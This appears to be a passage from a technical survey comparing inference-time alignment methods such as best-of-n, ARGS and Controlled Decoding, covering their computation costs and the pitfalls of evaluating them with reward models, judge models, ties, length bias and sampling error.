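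Guided decoding can show its first word sooner than best-of-n, even when it takes longer to finish. For a 500-token answer at the speed that Singh and Chowdhury measured, best-of-n would show nothing for at least seven seconds. A guided decoder that takes twice as long per token would finish after about 14 seconds, but after a short prompt its first word would appear in a fraction of a second.

### Adapting n to the prompt

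In the formula for best-of-n, n is the same for every prompt. Using a fixed n wastes computation on prompts where the first few answers are already about as good as the base model can produce, and several methods are designed to draw more samples for the prompts where they help more.

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) divides a fixed number of samples among a batch of prompts in two rounds. The first round draws a few answers to every prompt and uses their scores to estimate the prompt's distribution of rewards. The algorithm uses this estimate to calculate how much each further sample is likely to raise the prompt's best score. In the second round, it assigns the remaining samples one by one to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

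Raman and colleagues illustrate the benefit of giving more samples to unsolved prompts with an example of two prompts and a budget of 50 samples. Each sampled answer succeeds 95% of the time on the first prompt and 5% of the time on the second. Drawing 25 samples for each prompt solves 1.72 prompts on average. Drawing ten for each and giving the other 30 to a prompt that still has no success raises the average to 1.87.

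In tests with 12 pairs of language and reward models and 50 batches of prompts, AdaBoN beat an even split of the same budget and remained competitive with even splits that had 20% more samples. At best, then, adaptation would make a matched n of 5.5 perform like 6.6 samples without it. The gain may be smaller, because Raman and colleagues designed the method for large budgets per prompt, and five or six samples leave little to reallocate after the first round.

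*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) presents an algorithm that decides after each answer whether to draw another. A fixed amount c is subtracted from the reward for every answer drawn. The best policy is to stop once the highest score so far exceeds a threshold τ, set so that the average amount by which a new answer would exceed τ is c, counting answers below τ as zero. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and c is 0.05, τ is about 3.0. One answer in 20 exceeds that threshold, so the policy draws 20 answers on average. The real distribution is unknown, so the algorithm starts with a cautiously high threshold and lowers it as it collects more scores.

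Kalayci and colleagues matched the reward of fixed best-of-n with 15–35% fewer answers on two sets of chat prompts, but their method draws answers one after another. At seven seconds per answer, 20 draws would take more than two minutes, while a parallel best-of-20 might finish in under ten seconds. Raman and colleagues limit AdaBoN to two rounds for this reason.

Singh and Chowdhury compared several stopping rules on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with a limit of 24 answers per problem. AdaBoN used about 19 answers per problem and got 71.4% right, compared with 71.0% for ordinary best-of-24. A Bayesian stopping rule from *BEACON* (2025) used about 23 and got 70.8%. Kalayci and colleagues' rule always stopped after four and got 68.6%. With a different reward model it used about 15, so the number of answers it uses depends heavily on the scale of the reward model's scores.

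Singh and Chowdhury's rule groups answers by their final result and stops sampling when it has strong evidence that more than half of the model's answers would give the same result. It used 61.7% fewer samples than best-of-512 and got 78.0% of questions right instead of 69.8%. This comparison favors the rule, though, because best-of-n had already reached 71.4% at n = 32 and got worse with more samples. A reward-weighted vote over all 512 answers, with no early stopping, got 77.8%, so voting accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The rule also works only for questions with a final result that a program can compare, which excludes most chat and writing.

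### Rejecting weak answers early

Another way to save computation is to abandon poor answers before they are complete. Sun and colleagues' speculative rejection starts with far more answers than the GPU could finish. When memory is nearly full, an ordinary reward model scores the unfinished text, and the algorithm drops the lowest-scoring answers, a fixed share of the total. It repeats this whenever memory runs short again, then returns the finished answer with the highest score.

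Ordinary reward models aren't trained on unfinished text, but early rejection only requires scores accurate enough to keep the answer that will score highest when complete. Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to one prompt and found a clear correlation between the scores after 256 tokens and the final scores. An ideal cut-off at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still kept the best answer. No one can know the ideal cut-off in advance, so a real system will save less.

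With Llama-3-8B as the language model, speculative rejection on one GPU matched the reward that best-of-n reached with 16 to 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,900 to 3,800 answers, in a similar amount of time. Some of this advantage may come from software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient inference system for their own method but used a standard library function for best-of-n.

Speculative rejection gained less with a model that had already gone through preference training. GPT-4-Turbo compared each method's answers with those of best-of-120, so a score of 50% means no improvement. Speculative rejection scored 73.6% with Llama-3-8B and 55.5% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the instruct model's shorter answers, which leave fewer opportunities to reject any. Best-of-3,840 also did little better than best-of-120 with that model, scoring 53.4%.

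Early rejection also changes the comparison at small n. Suppose a reranker starts 12 answers, scores them a quarter of the way through and finishes only the best three. The first quarter takes as much computation as three complete answers and the rest as much as 2.25, for a total of 5.25. A guided decoder with a matched n of 5.5 would then be compared with the best of 12 candidates instead of five or six, although the reranker would lose some of that advantage if it rejected good answers too soon.

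### Spreading training cost over queries

The computation counted per answer excludes training, which value functions need, just as PPO and DPO do. Han and colleagues trained value functions on between 32,000 and 96,000 answers sampled from the base model, and the guided model's reward was still rising at 96,000.

A rough calculation shows how many queries it takes for retraining to pay off. *Attention Latent Feedback* counts the backward pass of training as twice the cost of the forward pass, so training on one token costs as much as running the model on three. Assume that every method trains once on 100,000 answers of the same length as those it will later serve, and ignore prompts and the cost of the reward model during training. The training costs per token are then:

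- **Value function:** B to generate the answer and 3S to train on it.
- **PPO:** 9B. Generating the answer, computing the base model's probabilities and estimating the value cost B each if the value model is as large as the language model. Updating the language model and the value model costs 3B each.
- **DPO:** 4B, of which 3B is for the update and B for the base model's probabilities. This assumes that the preference pairs already exist.

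The break-even point is the extra training cost of PPO or DPO divided by what it saves on each query:

| Alternative to retraining | Extra cost per token served | Queries until PPO is cheaper | Queries until DPO is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided decoding, k = 10, ρ = 1 | 10 B | 50,000 | 0 |
| Guided decoding, k = 10, ρ = 1/20 | 0.5 B | 1.6 million | 570,000 |
| Best-of-16, ρ = 1/20 | 15.8 B | 57,000 | 25,000 |

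Training a value function as large as the base model takes as much computation as DPO, and guided decoding must also run it on every query, so DPO uses less computation in total from the first query. With a small value function, guided decoding can answer hundreds of thousands of queries before its total computation exceeds DPO's. A public chatbot may receive that many queries in less than a day, but a research group might never reach that number.

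These figures hold only if the first training run succeeds. Han and colleagues tried three learning rates for each value function, and all three runs could use the same samples because the base model never changed. For PPO on a chat task, they tested more than 20 combinations of settings and still found training unstable. Each PPO run also has to generate its own answers. With 20 PPO runs and three value-function runs, the first break-even point in the table rises from 50,000 queries to 1.7 million.

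The computation spent on training also depends on the number of base models. Rashid and colleagues point out that the same reward model can guide any base model, while DPO has to fine-tune each one separately. An organisation that replaces its base model every few months has to repeat DPO each time, and the computation for each training run is spread over only a few months of queries.

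## Measuring whether the answers are better

The quality of a method's answers is harder to measure than its KL divergence or computation, because a better answer is one that people would prefer, and asking people is slow and expensive. Most papers on guided decoding therefore report the guiding reward model's own score, the score of a separate reward model, or a language model's judgments. ARGS, which guides decoding with an ordinary reward model, is a useful example of these measures because later papers copied its evaluation.

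### The guiding reward model's own score

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. They then trained a reward model of the same size on the dataset's answer pairs, and it matched the crowd workers' choices on 74.58% of validation pairs. The decoder considered ten candidates for each token, with a guidance weight of 1.5, and always appended the one with the highest combined score. It generated at most 128 tokens per answer.

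The paper's main result is a 19.56% rise in average reward over greedy decoding, which always appends the most probable token. But the same reward model helped choose the tokens and computed this average. The rise shows that ARGS works as a search procedure, even though the reward model was not trained on unfinished text. It is weak evidence that the answers are better, because a decoder that exploited the reward model's errors would also raise the score. Khanov and colleagues also chose the guidance weight that gave the highest average reward on validation data, so they tuned ARGS to the same measure they reported.

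The percentage increase in reward is meaningless because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The appendix gives average rewards of 5.732 for greedy decoding and 6.872 for ARGS. Subtracting 5 from every score would turn the same improvement into a rise of 156%. Only the difference of 1.14 points can be interpreted. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a 76% preference for ARGS, if the reward model is right and the gap is the same on every prompt.

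### A held-out scorer

A held-out scorer is a reward model that is not used for guidance, ranking or training. If a method also raises this scorer's scores, it has done more than exploit the quirks of one reward model.

In the ARGS paper, Khanov and colleagues guided OPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters with reward models of 125 million and 350 million parameters, and always used the 350-million one for scoring. ARGS scored higher than greedy decoding even when the 125-million model guided it, so that the guide and the scorer were different models. This is weak evidence of better answers, though, because the two reward models share an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe, so they probably share many errors. A scorer trained by another team on other data would be a stronger check.

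Researchers also need to know whether a scorer can tell good answers from bad ones, and the usual statistic, correlation across all answers, can mislead. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so the overall correlation mainly reflected agreement about which prompts got good answers. Picking the top-scored of the four answers achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect choice would have achieved.

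Overall correlation can still be good enough for comparing two methods' averages over many prompts, as Landesberg notes. But it is a poor guide to how well a scorer will work in best-of-n, which depends entirely on ranking answers to the same prompt.

### A judge model

For their other main result, Khanov and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers to each of 300 prompts, one from ARGS and one from another method, in random order, and asked it to score both from 1 to 10. They report the share of prompts on which ARGS scored at least as high as the other method. The table lists these shares beside the other methods' average rewards. Top-k and nucleus sampling pick each token at random from the more probable ones, and contrastive search penalises repetition.

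| Opponent | Opponent's average reward | ARGS better or tied, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.732 | 64.33% |
| Top-k sampling | 5.476 | 54.33% |
| Contrastive search | 5.245 | 62.00% |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.117 | 55.33% |

Greedy decoding has the highest reward of the four baselines, yet ARGS did best against it when GPT-4 was the judge. The abstract reports only that result, 64.33%. ARGS had a much smaller advantage over top-k and nucleus sampling, which are closer to how people normally run chat models. Even the 64.33% is well below the 76% that the reward gap implies, although part of the shortfall could come from gaps that vary between prompts.

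A judge model provides a measure of quality separate from the reward model, and Khanov and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time. The effect of the remaining disagreement depends on its cause. If a judge errs at random on 20% of prompts, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 56%, so random errors make real differences look smaller. Systematic preferences are worse because they can create differences that people would not see.

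### Counting ties

The "better or tied" score counts every tie as a win. If two methods are equally good and tie on a share t of prompts, each scores 50% plus half of t. Xu and colleagues, who followed the ARGS evaluation, found ties on about 5% to 8% of prompts. If ARGS and top-k sampling tied on 8.7% of prompts, the 54.33% score would mean that ARGS won and lost equally often. The result against greedy decoding is more robust. It would still be about 60% if 8% of prompts were ties and each tie counted as half a win.

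The number of ties depends heavily on how researchers prompt the judge. In one of Landesberg's tests, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs when it scored them separately, but rated only 3.9% of pairs as ties when it compared the answers directly. At the 59.8% tie rate, two equally good methods would each be "better or tied" about 80% of the time.

Counting ties as successes can even reverse a ranking. *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024) trained Llama-2 7B to write arguments with several methods and had GPT-4 compare each result with the model before that training. Two of the methods were CPO and KTO, both relatives of DPO:

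| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties count as wins | Ties count as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 52.5% | 4% | 43.5% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| KTO | 46% | 13.5% | 40.5% | 59.5% | 52.8% |

KTO comes out ahead if ties count as wins, but only because it tied more often.

Papers also differ in how they handle prompts where the judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) discards these prompts, while *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) counts them as ties, each worth half a win. Suppose a judge picks method A in both orders on 45% of prompts, picks B in both orders on 25%, and switches on the other 30%. Method A's win rate is then 64% under the first rule and 60% under the second. Rafailov and colleagues avoided ties by requiring GPT-4 to answer "A" or "B", which forces a guess when the answers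 are equally good.

Readers can convert between most of these conventions if a paper gives wins, ties and losses separately, as Xu and colleagues do. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) also does this in its test of whether judges favour answers with added citation markers and source titles. But *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* still uses the ARGS convention. It reports "win-tie" rates on 300 prompts, averaging 67% to 70%, and concludes that reward hacking does not explain its gains. Those averages would stay above 60% with 8% ties, so GPT-4 probably did prefer the method's answers. The rates don't show whether the method exploited a preference that GPT-4 and the reward model share.

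### Length and output limits

The best-known preference of this kind is for long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50% by definition, but it fell to 22.9% when the model was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. Changing one line of the prompt moved the win rate by 41 points, far more than most differences between decoding methods.

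Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a regression. It predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

probability that the judge prefers the model = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off for large differences. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted regression and averaging the predictions over all instructions gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers had been equally long.

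This correction narrowed the baseline model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's model ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public votes on pairs of answers. The open models that had gone through RLHF fell the most places in the ranking, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from the length of their answers.

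The correction for length is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the length requested. A regression on length also can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may score answers too low when they are longer because they are more helpful.

ARGS used no length correction, and it told GPT-4 to reward "level of detail", among other things. In one published example, a user asks for advice on job interviews. Greedy decoding produces only a question about what kind of work the user wants, which the user has already answered, while ARGS produces a paragraph of advice. Most people would prefer the ARGS answer, but without the lengths of the answers in all 300 pairs, nobody can say how much of the 64.33% came from better content.

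The limit of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, keeps any method from winning with very long answers, but it also hides problems that develop later in a text. Even within the limit, another ARGS example, about winter gloves, has seven consecutive sentences that begin "They are also". When Xu and colleagues re-ran ARGS on a benchmark with longer answers, its output often degenerated into gibberish. A short limit also suits ARGS because the method is designed to raise the reward of the text so far at every step, so it has already optimised an answer that is cut off at an arbitrary point.

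### Sampling error

A win rate is estimated from a sample of prompts, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the win rate and m is the number of prompts. For a 50% win rate on 300 prompts, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends almost 6 points either way. The interval for ARGS is about 59% to 70% against greedy decoding and about 49% to 60% against top-k sampling. The second interval includes 50% even before any allowance for ties.

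Some papers report much smaller error bars. In Xu and colleagues' comparison with DPO, their guided decoder GenARM won 48.00% of the time, tied 6.89% and lost 45.11%. Counting each tie as half a win, they report a win rate of 51.44 ± 0.35%. With 300 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is about 2.8 points, eight times the reported figure, so the error bar can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same prompts. The percentages fit this explanation, because each corresponds to a whole number of comparisons out of 900, the total from three runs over 300 prompts.

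Repeated runs show how consistent the generation and judging are, but not whether the result would hold on other prompts. A win rate of 51.44% would need more than 4,000 prompts for its 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions give a standard error of about 1.8 points. When two methods have each been compared with a common baseline, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is larger, up to about 4 points with 300 prompts per comparison.

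### People

Human judgments are the closest measure of what these methods are meant to improve, but Khanov and colleagues collected none. Human judgments are also imperfect. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because their human annotators, like the judge model, preferred long answers, so a judge model can agree closely with people and still reward padding. Dubois and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena as only a "silver standard" because its users may respond more to surface features than to accuracy, which is harder to check.

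In the experiments on argument writing, human annotators also chose "tie" more often than GPT-4 did, apparently because it was hard to say which of two short, relevant arguments was better. If ties counted as successes, the same answers could score higher with human judges for that reason alone. Human votes are subject to sampling error just as a judge model's are, and human studies often have fewer votes because each one costs more.

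### PPO and DPO in the ARGS experiments

Khanov and colleagues also compared ARGS with retraining. They used OPT-1.3b, a small model even in 2024, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains Reddit posts and replies. A 350-million-parameter reward model guided ARGS, trained the PPO model, and computed the average reward of all three methods:

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
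|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the answer. Diversity is the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences in an answer.

The reward column is reasonably fair to PPO, which used the same reward model, but less fair to DPO, which never used it. The gap of 0.10 between ARGS and PPO corresponds to a preference of only 52.5% for ARGS, but GPT-4 rated ARGS better than or equal to PPO 72.33% of the time. If the two methods were equally good, 45% of the comparisons would have to be ties to produce that figure. GPT-4's ratings more likely reflect faults in the PPO answers that the reward model didn't penalize, and PPO's low coherence score supports this explanation. Reward and win rate can also rank methods differently.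 Han and colleagues had a PPO model with a higher reward but a lower win rate than a competing method.

The diversity scores suggest that the baselines were weak. A score of 0.096 means that, on average, fewer than half of the word sequences in a DPO answer were distinct, so the model repeated itself heavily. Khanov and colleagues report in their appendix that they trained PPO for one epoch with the default settings of a public code library. For DPO they list a single configuration, also trained for one epoch, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Xu and colleagues used a rate 100 times lower when they trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter scorer with a closely related loss. Smaller models tolerate higher rates, so the difference does not prove that the DPO run went wrong, but a search over settings might well have produced a better model.

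Khanov and colleagues tuned the settings of ARGS but not those of PPO, and they report no KL divergence for any method. The experiment shows that guided decoding can match the reward of one untuned PPO run on a small model, but it does not establish that guidance is as good as RLHF.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where the answers stop improving or get worse. It is the main reason to distrust the guiding reward model's score, and best-of-n is as prone to it as RLHF. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring of many answers tends to be one that the reward model scored too high.

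A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the 5% of answers that a reward model scores highest are worthless, and the true quality of every other answer equals its rank, from 0 to 0.95. The average true quality of the answer that best-of-n picks is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. It rises from 0.45 for a single answer to 0.62 at n = 4, then falls to 0.39 at n = 16, which is worse than not reranking. Meanwhile the average rank according to the reward model climbs from 0.50 to 0.94, so the reward model's scores don't reveal the decline.

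Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n grows, the average true reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (as in the example), or fall and then recover. For the case where it rises and then falls, they provide an algorithm that a researcher with some true scores can use to look for the peak and stop there.

In the more realistic experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, ranked the answers, and an established reward model's scores were treated as the true reward. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as n increased, and choosing n well avoided the decline. In others the small reward model was misleading throughout, and it was best to use the base model without reranking.

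Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, found the same pattern with answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. They used 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. When a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model ranked the answers, the score of the chosen answer kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. They also tried to find the best n while knowing the true result of only one answer per problem. At n = 256, feedback on 3,973 problems carried about as much information as 25 direct observations, because best-of-256 rarely chooses the answer whose result is known. Their more cautious rule therefore increases n only if the lower end of a confidence interval shows an improvement over a single answer.

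These results concern methods that choose among complete answers, and a token-by-token decoder can fail differently. When Khanov and colleagues raised the guidance weight of ARGS too far, even the score from the reward model guiding it began to fall. They suspect that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately but make the rest of the answer worse. Best-of-n can't fail this way, because adding candidates never lowers the highest score.

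### Expected reward and win rate

Theoretical results about best-of-n also depend on how success is measured. Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that best-of-n is suboptimal when the goal is a high average true reward and the reward model has a small squared error. They proposed a more complicated method with better guarantees. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by measuring success as the win rate against the base model, counting ties as half a win. They argue that when the only evidence is pairwise choices, it's unclear whether true rewards have meaningful numerical values.

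They also measure the reward model's error differently, as the share ε of pairs of base-model answers that it orders wrongly. Best-of-n's shortfall in win rate, compared with any chosen target distribution of good answers, is then at most a constant times

n × ε × log(1/ε) + E

E is the part of the target's probability that exceeds n/log(1/ε) times the base model's probability for the same answers. The first term grows with n and represents over-optimisation. The second shrinks with n, because a larger sample is more likely to include answers that the base model rarely writes. Tuning n means balancing the two. Sriraman and Block prove that properly tuned best-of-n has the best worst-case guarantee of any method that samples answers and scores them, up to a logarithmic factor.

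Rare answers with extreme rewards account for much of the difference from the earlier result. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 1,000 points and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. Those rare answers contribute one point to the base model's average reward, more than all the others together, so misjudging them greatly reduces expected reward. But they appear in only about 0.2% of random pairs, so they have little effect on the win rate.

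The guarantee is weak for reward models of ordinary accuracy. In the proof, the share of comparisons that the reward model gets wrong can rise from ε for typical answers to as much as nε for best-of-n's answers. The ARGS reward model's validation accuracy suggests an ε of roughly 25%. With that ε, the limit reaches 100% at n = 4 and is uninformative for larger n. The true ε may be lower, since some of the model's disagreement with human labels comes from inconsistency in the labels.

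Sriraman and Block also propose a variant meant to avoid over-optimisation as n grows. It draws n answers and returns a random one from the top-scoring 1/M of them, where M is a fixed number. Drawing more answers then no longer leads to choosing ever more extreme scores, although M still needs tuning. The paper has no experiments, and its optimality result covers only methods that sample complete answers and rank them. Guided decoding also uses the base model's next-token probabilities, so the result does not rule out that it could achieve a higher win rate.

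## The Controlled Decoding experiments on reward and divergence

The ARGS experiments compared guided decoding with a single DPO configuration and an untuned PPO run, and reported no KL figures. For Controlled Decoding (ICML 2024), Mudgal and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained PPO, DPO and a DPO variant several times each. They also tested tokenwise guidance (guided decoding one token at a time), blockwise best-of-n and ordinary best-of-n, and plotted length or win rate against KL divergence from the base model for all the methods on the same axes.

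### CD-FUDGE and CD-Q

Tokenwise guidance and blockwise best-of-n both use a value function V, which predicts the final reward from unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues trained V in two ways, and the choice of method affected the results.

CD-FUDGE takes its name from FUDGE, a guided decoder that Kevin Yang and Dan Klein published in 2021. From every prefix of a base-model answer y, V learns to predict the score of the whole answer by minimising

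½ × Σₜ (V(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y))²

The score of one answer is a noisy target, because the base model could have continued the same prefix in many other ways. With enough data the noise averages out, since the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the average gradient of this loss equals the gradient they would get if they knew the true mean reward for each prefix.

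CD-Q is their own method and borrows from Q-learning, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. It replaces the score with the average of V's own predictions one token later:

target at position t = Σ_z p(z | x, y₁…yₜ) × V(x, y₁…yₜ, z)

At the end of the answer, the target is the reward itself. Suppose that after some prefix the base model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and one leads to a reward of 0 and the other to a reward of 2. CD-FUDGE trains on 0 or 2, depending on which answer the base model wrote, whereas CD-Q always trains on their average, 1, once V has learned the values of the two continuations. But with CD-Q, V learns from its own predictions, so an error late in the answer spreads to earlier positions. CD-Q also needs the base model's probabilities for every next token during training.

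V scores the whole vocabulary in one pass when it guides token by token. V was built from the same model as the base model, so tokenwise guidance takes about twice the computation of ordinary generation, and its matched n is 1.

### Models and baselines

The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest in a family Google released in 2023. The reward model and the retrained models also started from PaLM 2-XXS. PaLM 2-L, the largest in the family, judged the answers.

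The DPO variant is IPO (identity preference optimisation). DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training can widen the gap without limit. IPO's loss instead targets a gap of fixed size, which is meant to reduce overfitting. Mudgal and colleagues used online versions of both methods, in which the preference labels come from the reward. This makes the comparison fairer than the one in the ARGS paper, but DPO and IPO are still trained on less information than the value function, because a preference pair records only which answer scored higher, not by how much.

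To trace a curve for each method, the researchers varied the KL penalty for PPO, DPO and IPO, the guidance weight for tokenwise guidance, and n for best-of-n and blockwise best-of-n. They also tried different learning rates for the retrained models until the models covered a similar range of KL. They concentrated on KL values below 10 because earlier research had found clear signs of overfitting above that. For the two best-of-n methods, they plotted upper bounds on the KL instead of sampled estimates.

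### Making answers longer

The first experiment rewarded longer answers. The models replied to conversations from Reddit, and a reply of T tokens earned log(T/1024), so doubling the length always added 0.69 to the reward. Length is an odd goal, but it is the true objective here and not a stand-in for human judgement, so no method can score well by exploiting a reward model's errors.

Tokenwise guidance with either value function gave longer answers than PPO, DPO and IPO at the same KL. Best-of-n also did better than PPO, in line with what Gao and colleagues had found. Blockwise best-of-n with CD-Q and 32-token blocks matched best-of-n with far fewer samples. Six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL as best-of-50. This is consistent with the KL bounds, which are 2.93 for best-of-50 and 0.96 per block for six candidates, or 2.88 over three blocks.

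Going from 50 samples to six cuts the number of samples about eightfold but the computation only about fourfold. Best-of-50 can rank answers by length just by counting tokens, so it uses at most 50 B per token of the final answer, where B is the computation the base model needs for one token. Blockwise best-of-n has to run V, which is as large as the base model, on every candidate, so six candidates take about 12 B. The real reduction is probably smaller, because best-of-50 keeps the longest answer, and the 49 it discards may take less computation to generate.

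Blockwise best-of-n did much worse with CD-FUDGE than with CD-Q. To find out why, Mudgal and colleagues used both value functions to predict the length of complete replies in the test set. CD-Q's predictions followed the actual lengths fairly well, but CD-FUDGE's were much noisier. The researchers suspect that this noise caused the poor result. That would also explain why CD-FUDGE did well in tokenwise guidance. Picking the highest of several noisy predictions tends to select the one that is most overestimated, whereas tokenwise guidance only shifts the probabilities a little at each step, and many small errors can cancel.

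Length is also unusually easy to control with tokenwise guidance. A decoder can lengthen almost any reply by making the end-of-sequence token less likely, while no single token has a comparable effect on helpfulness.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries

For the second task, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's public preference data about helpful and harmless answers, which ARGS also used. They then used it to train the value functions and the retrained models on the Reddit conversations, with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless replies. PaLM 2-L compared each method's replies with the base model's and had to answer "1" or "2", so there were no ties. Because PaLM 2-L was not used for guidance or training, these win rates are better evidence of quality than the reward model's own scores, although a judge from the same family may share some of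 the reward model's preferences.

The ranking of the methods changed. Tokenwise guidance improved little on the retrained baselines. Blockwise best-of-n improved on them by a large margin with both value functions, but neither blockwise version matched ordinary best-of-n.

The third task was to summarise Reddit posts. Mudgal and colleagues trained another reward model on people's choices between summaries in the TL;DR dataset, and again used PaLM 2-L as the judge. Blockwise best-of-n did better than IPO but worse than best-of-n. It therefore did about as well as best-of-n only on the length task, where the reward was exact and the value function could predict much of it from the text already written.

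Best-of-n is hard to beat on win rate at a given KL because it is already close to the limit, at least when the judge agrees with the reward model used for ranking. Blockwise best-of-n could instead offer a similar win rate with less computation.

### The accuracy of the value functions

The shortfall probably arose because the value functions were less accurate at scoring answers than the reward model used to train them. Mudgal and colleagues tested all three on complete answers from the Anthropic data, using 1,500 pairs from the training set and 1,500 from the test set. The table shows how often each scored the human-preferred answer higher.

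| | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q | 62.4% | 63.1% |

With 1,500 pairs the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the two value functions are indistinguishable, but the 8-point gap between them and the reward model is too large to be noise. Guessing would give 50%, so the value functions kept only about 60% of the reward model's advantage over chance on the test pairs. Best-of-n avoids this loss because it ranks with the reward model itself.

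Mudgal and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to noisy training data, but that can't be the whole explanation. The test used finished answers, and at the last token of a finished answer both training methods use the reward model's exact score as the target, which has no noise. Noisy targets at earlier tokens may still have reduced accuracy, since the same network has to fit all the targets. The change of data may also have reduced it, because the value functions were trained on replies to Reddit conversations but tested on answers from Anthropic's dataset. If that was the main cause, they may have been more accurate on the Reddit replies they actually had to rank.

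*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) describes a related weakness. A value function trained only on the base model's answers is unreliable on text that the base model would seldom write, and strong guidance produces more of that text. The paper proposes generating answers with the guided decoder, training the value function on them, and repeating the process. Zhou and colleagues also collect new training data from the steered model. In their tests on mathematics problems, a second round raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

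The weakness should hurt tokenwise guidance most. Two versions of an answer that differ in one token usually have nearly the same expected reward, so even a small error in V can outweigh the difference. Two 32-token continuations can differ much more, for example when one refuses a request and the other complies. A scorer that is right 63% of the time may therefore be good enough to choose between continuations but useless for choosing between tokens. This fits the results on helpfulness, although Mudgal and colleagues did not measure accuracy on unfinished answers.

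### Block size and equal compute

If larger differences between candidates are easier to judge, longer blocks should work better. Mudgal and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness task by shortening the blocks from 32 tokens, and the win rate at a given KL generally fell. They did not try blocks much longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-n would have disappeared.

Part of this result may come from using an upper bound to calculate KL. For a 128-token answer with four candidates per block, the bound is 2.5 with blocks of 32 tokens, 5.1 with blocks of 16 and 10.2 with blocks of 8. The bound is also loosest for short blocks, so they would look worse on the plot even if their answers were just as good at the same true KL.

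Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, compared blockwise selection with best-of-n at equal compute instead of equal KL, and got the opposite ranking. They used eight open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Best-of-n generated 30 complete answers, and blockwise selection used the same number of tokens to choose block by block. GPT-4.1 compared the results with each model's ordinary answers to 300 prompts from the Anthropic data. Blockwise selection won 73% to 80% of these comparisons and best-of-30 won 62% to 77%. Blockwise selection was ahead with every model, by 6.5 points on average. Three of the eight models showed gaps of only one to four points, too small to mean much individually given the sampling error, but the agreement across models is stronger evidence.

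The two studies do not contradict each other. Selecting from an average of 30 candidates per block moves the answers much further from the base model than best-of-30 does. Over four blocks with 30 candidates each, the bound on divergence is 9.7, compared with 2.4 for best-of-30. Quamar and colleagues allowed blockwise selection this extra divergence, while Mudgal and colleagues' plots account for it. Quamar and colleagues also rated unfinished text with an existing 0.3-billion-parameter reward model, so they did not depend on a value function that had lost much of its teacher's accuracy.

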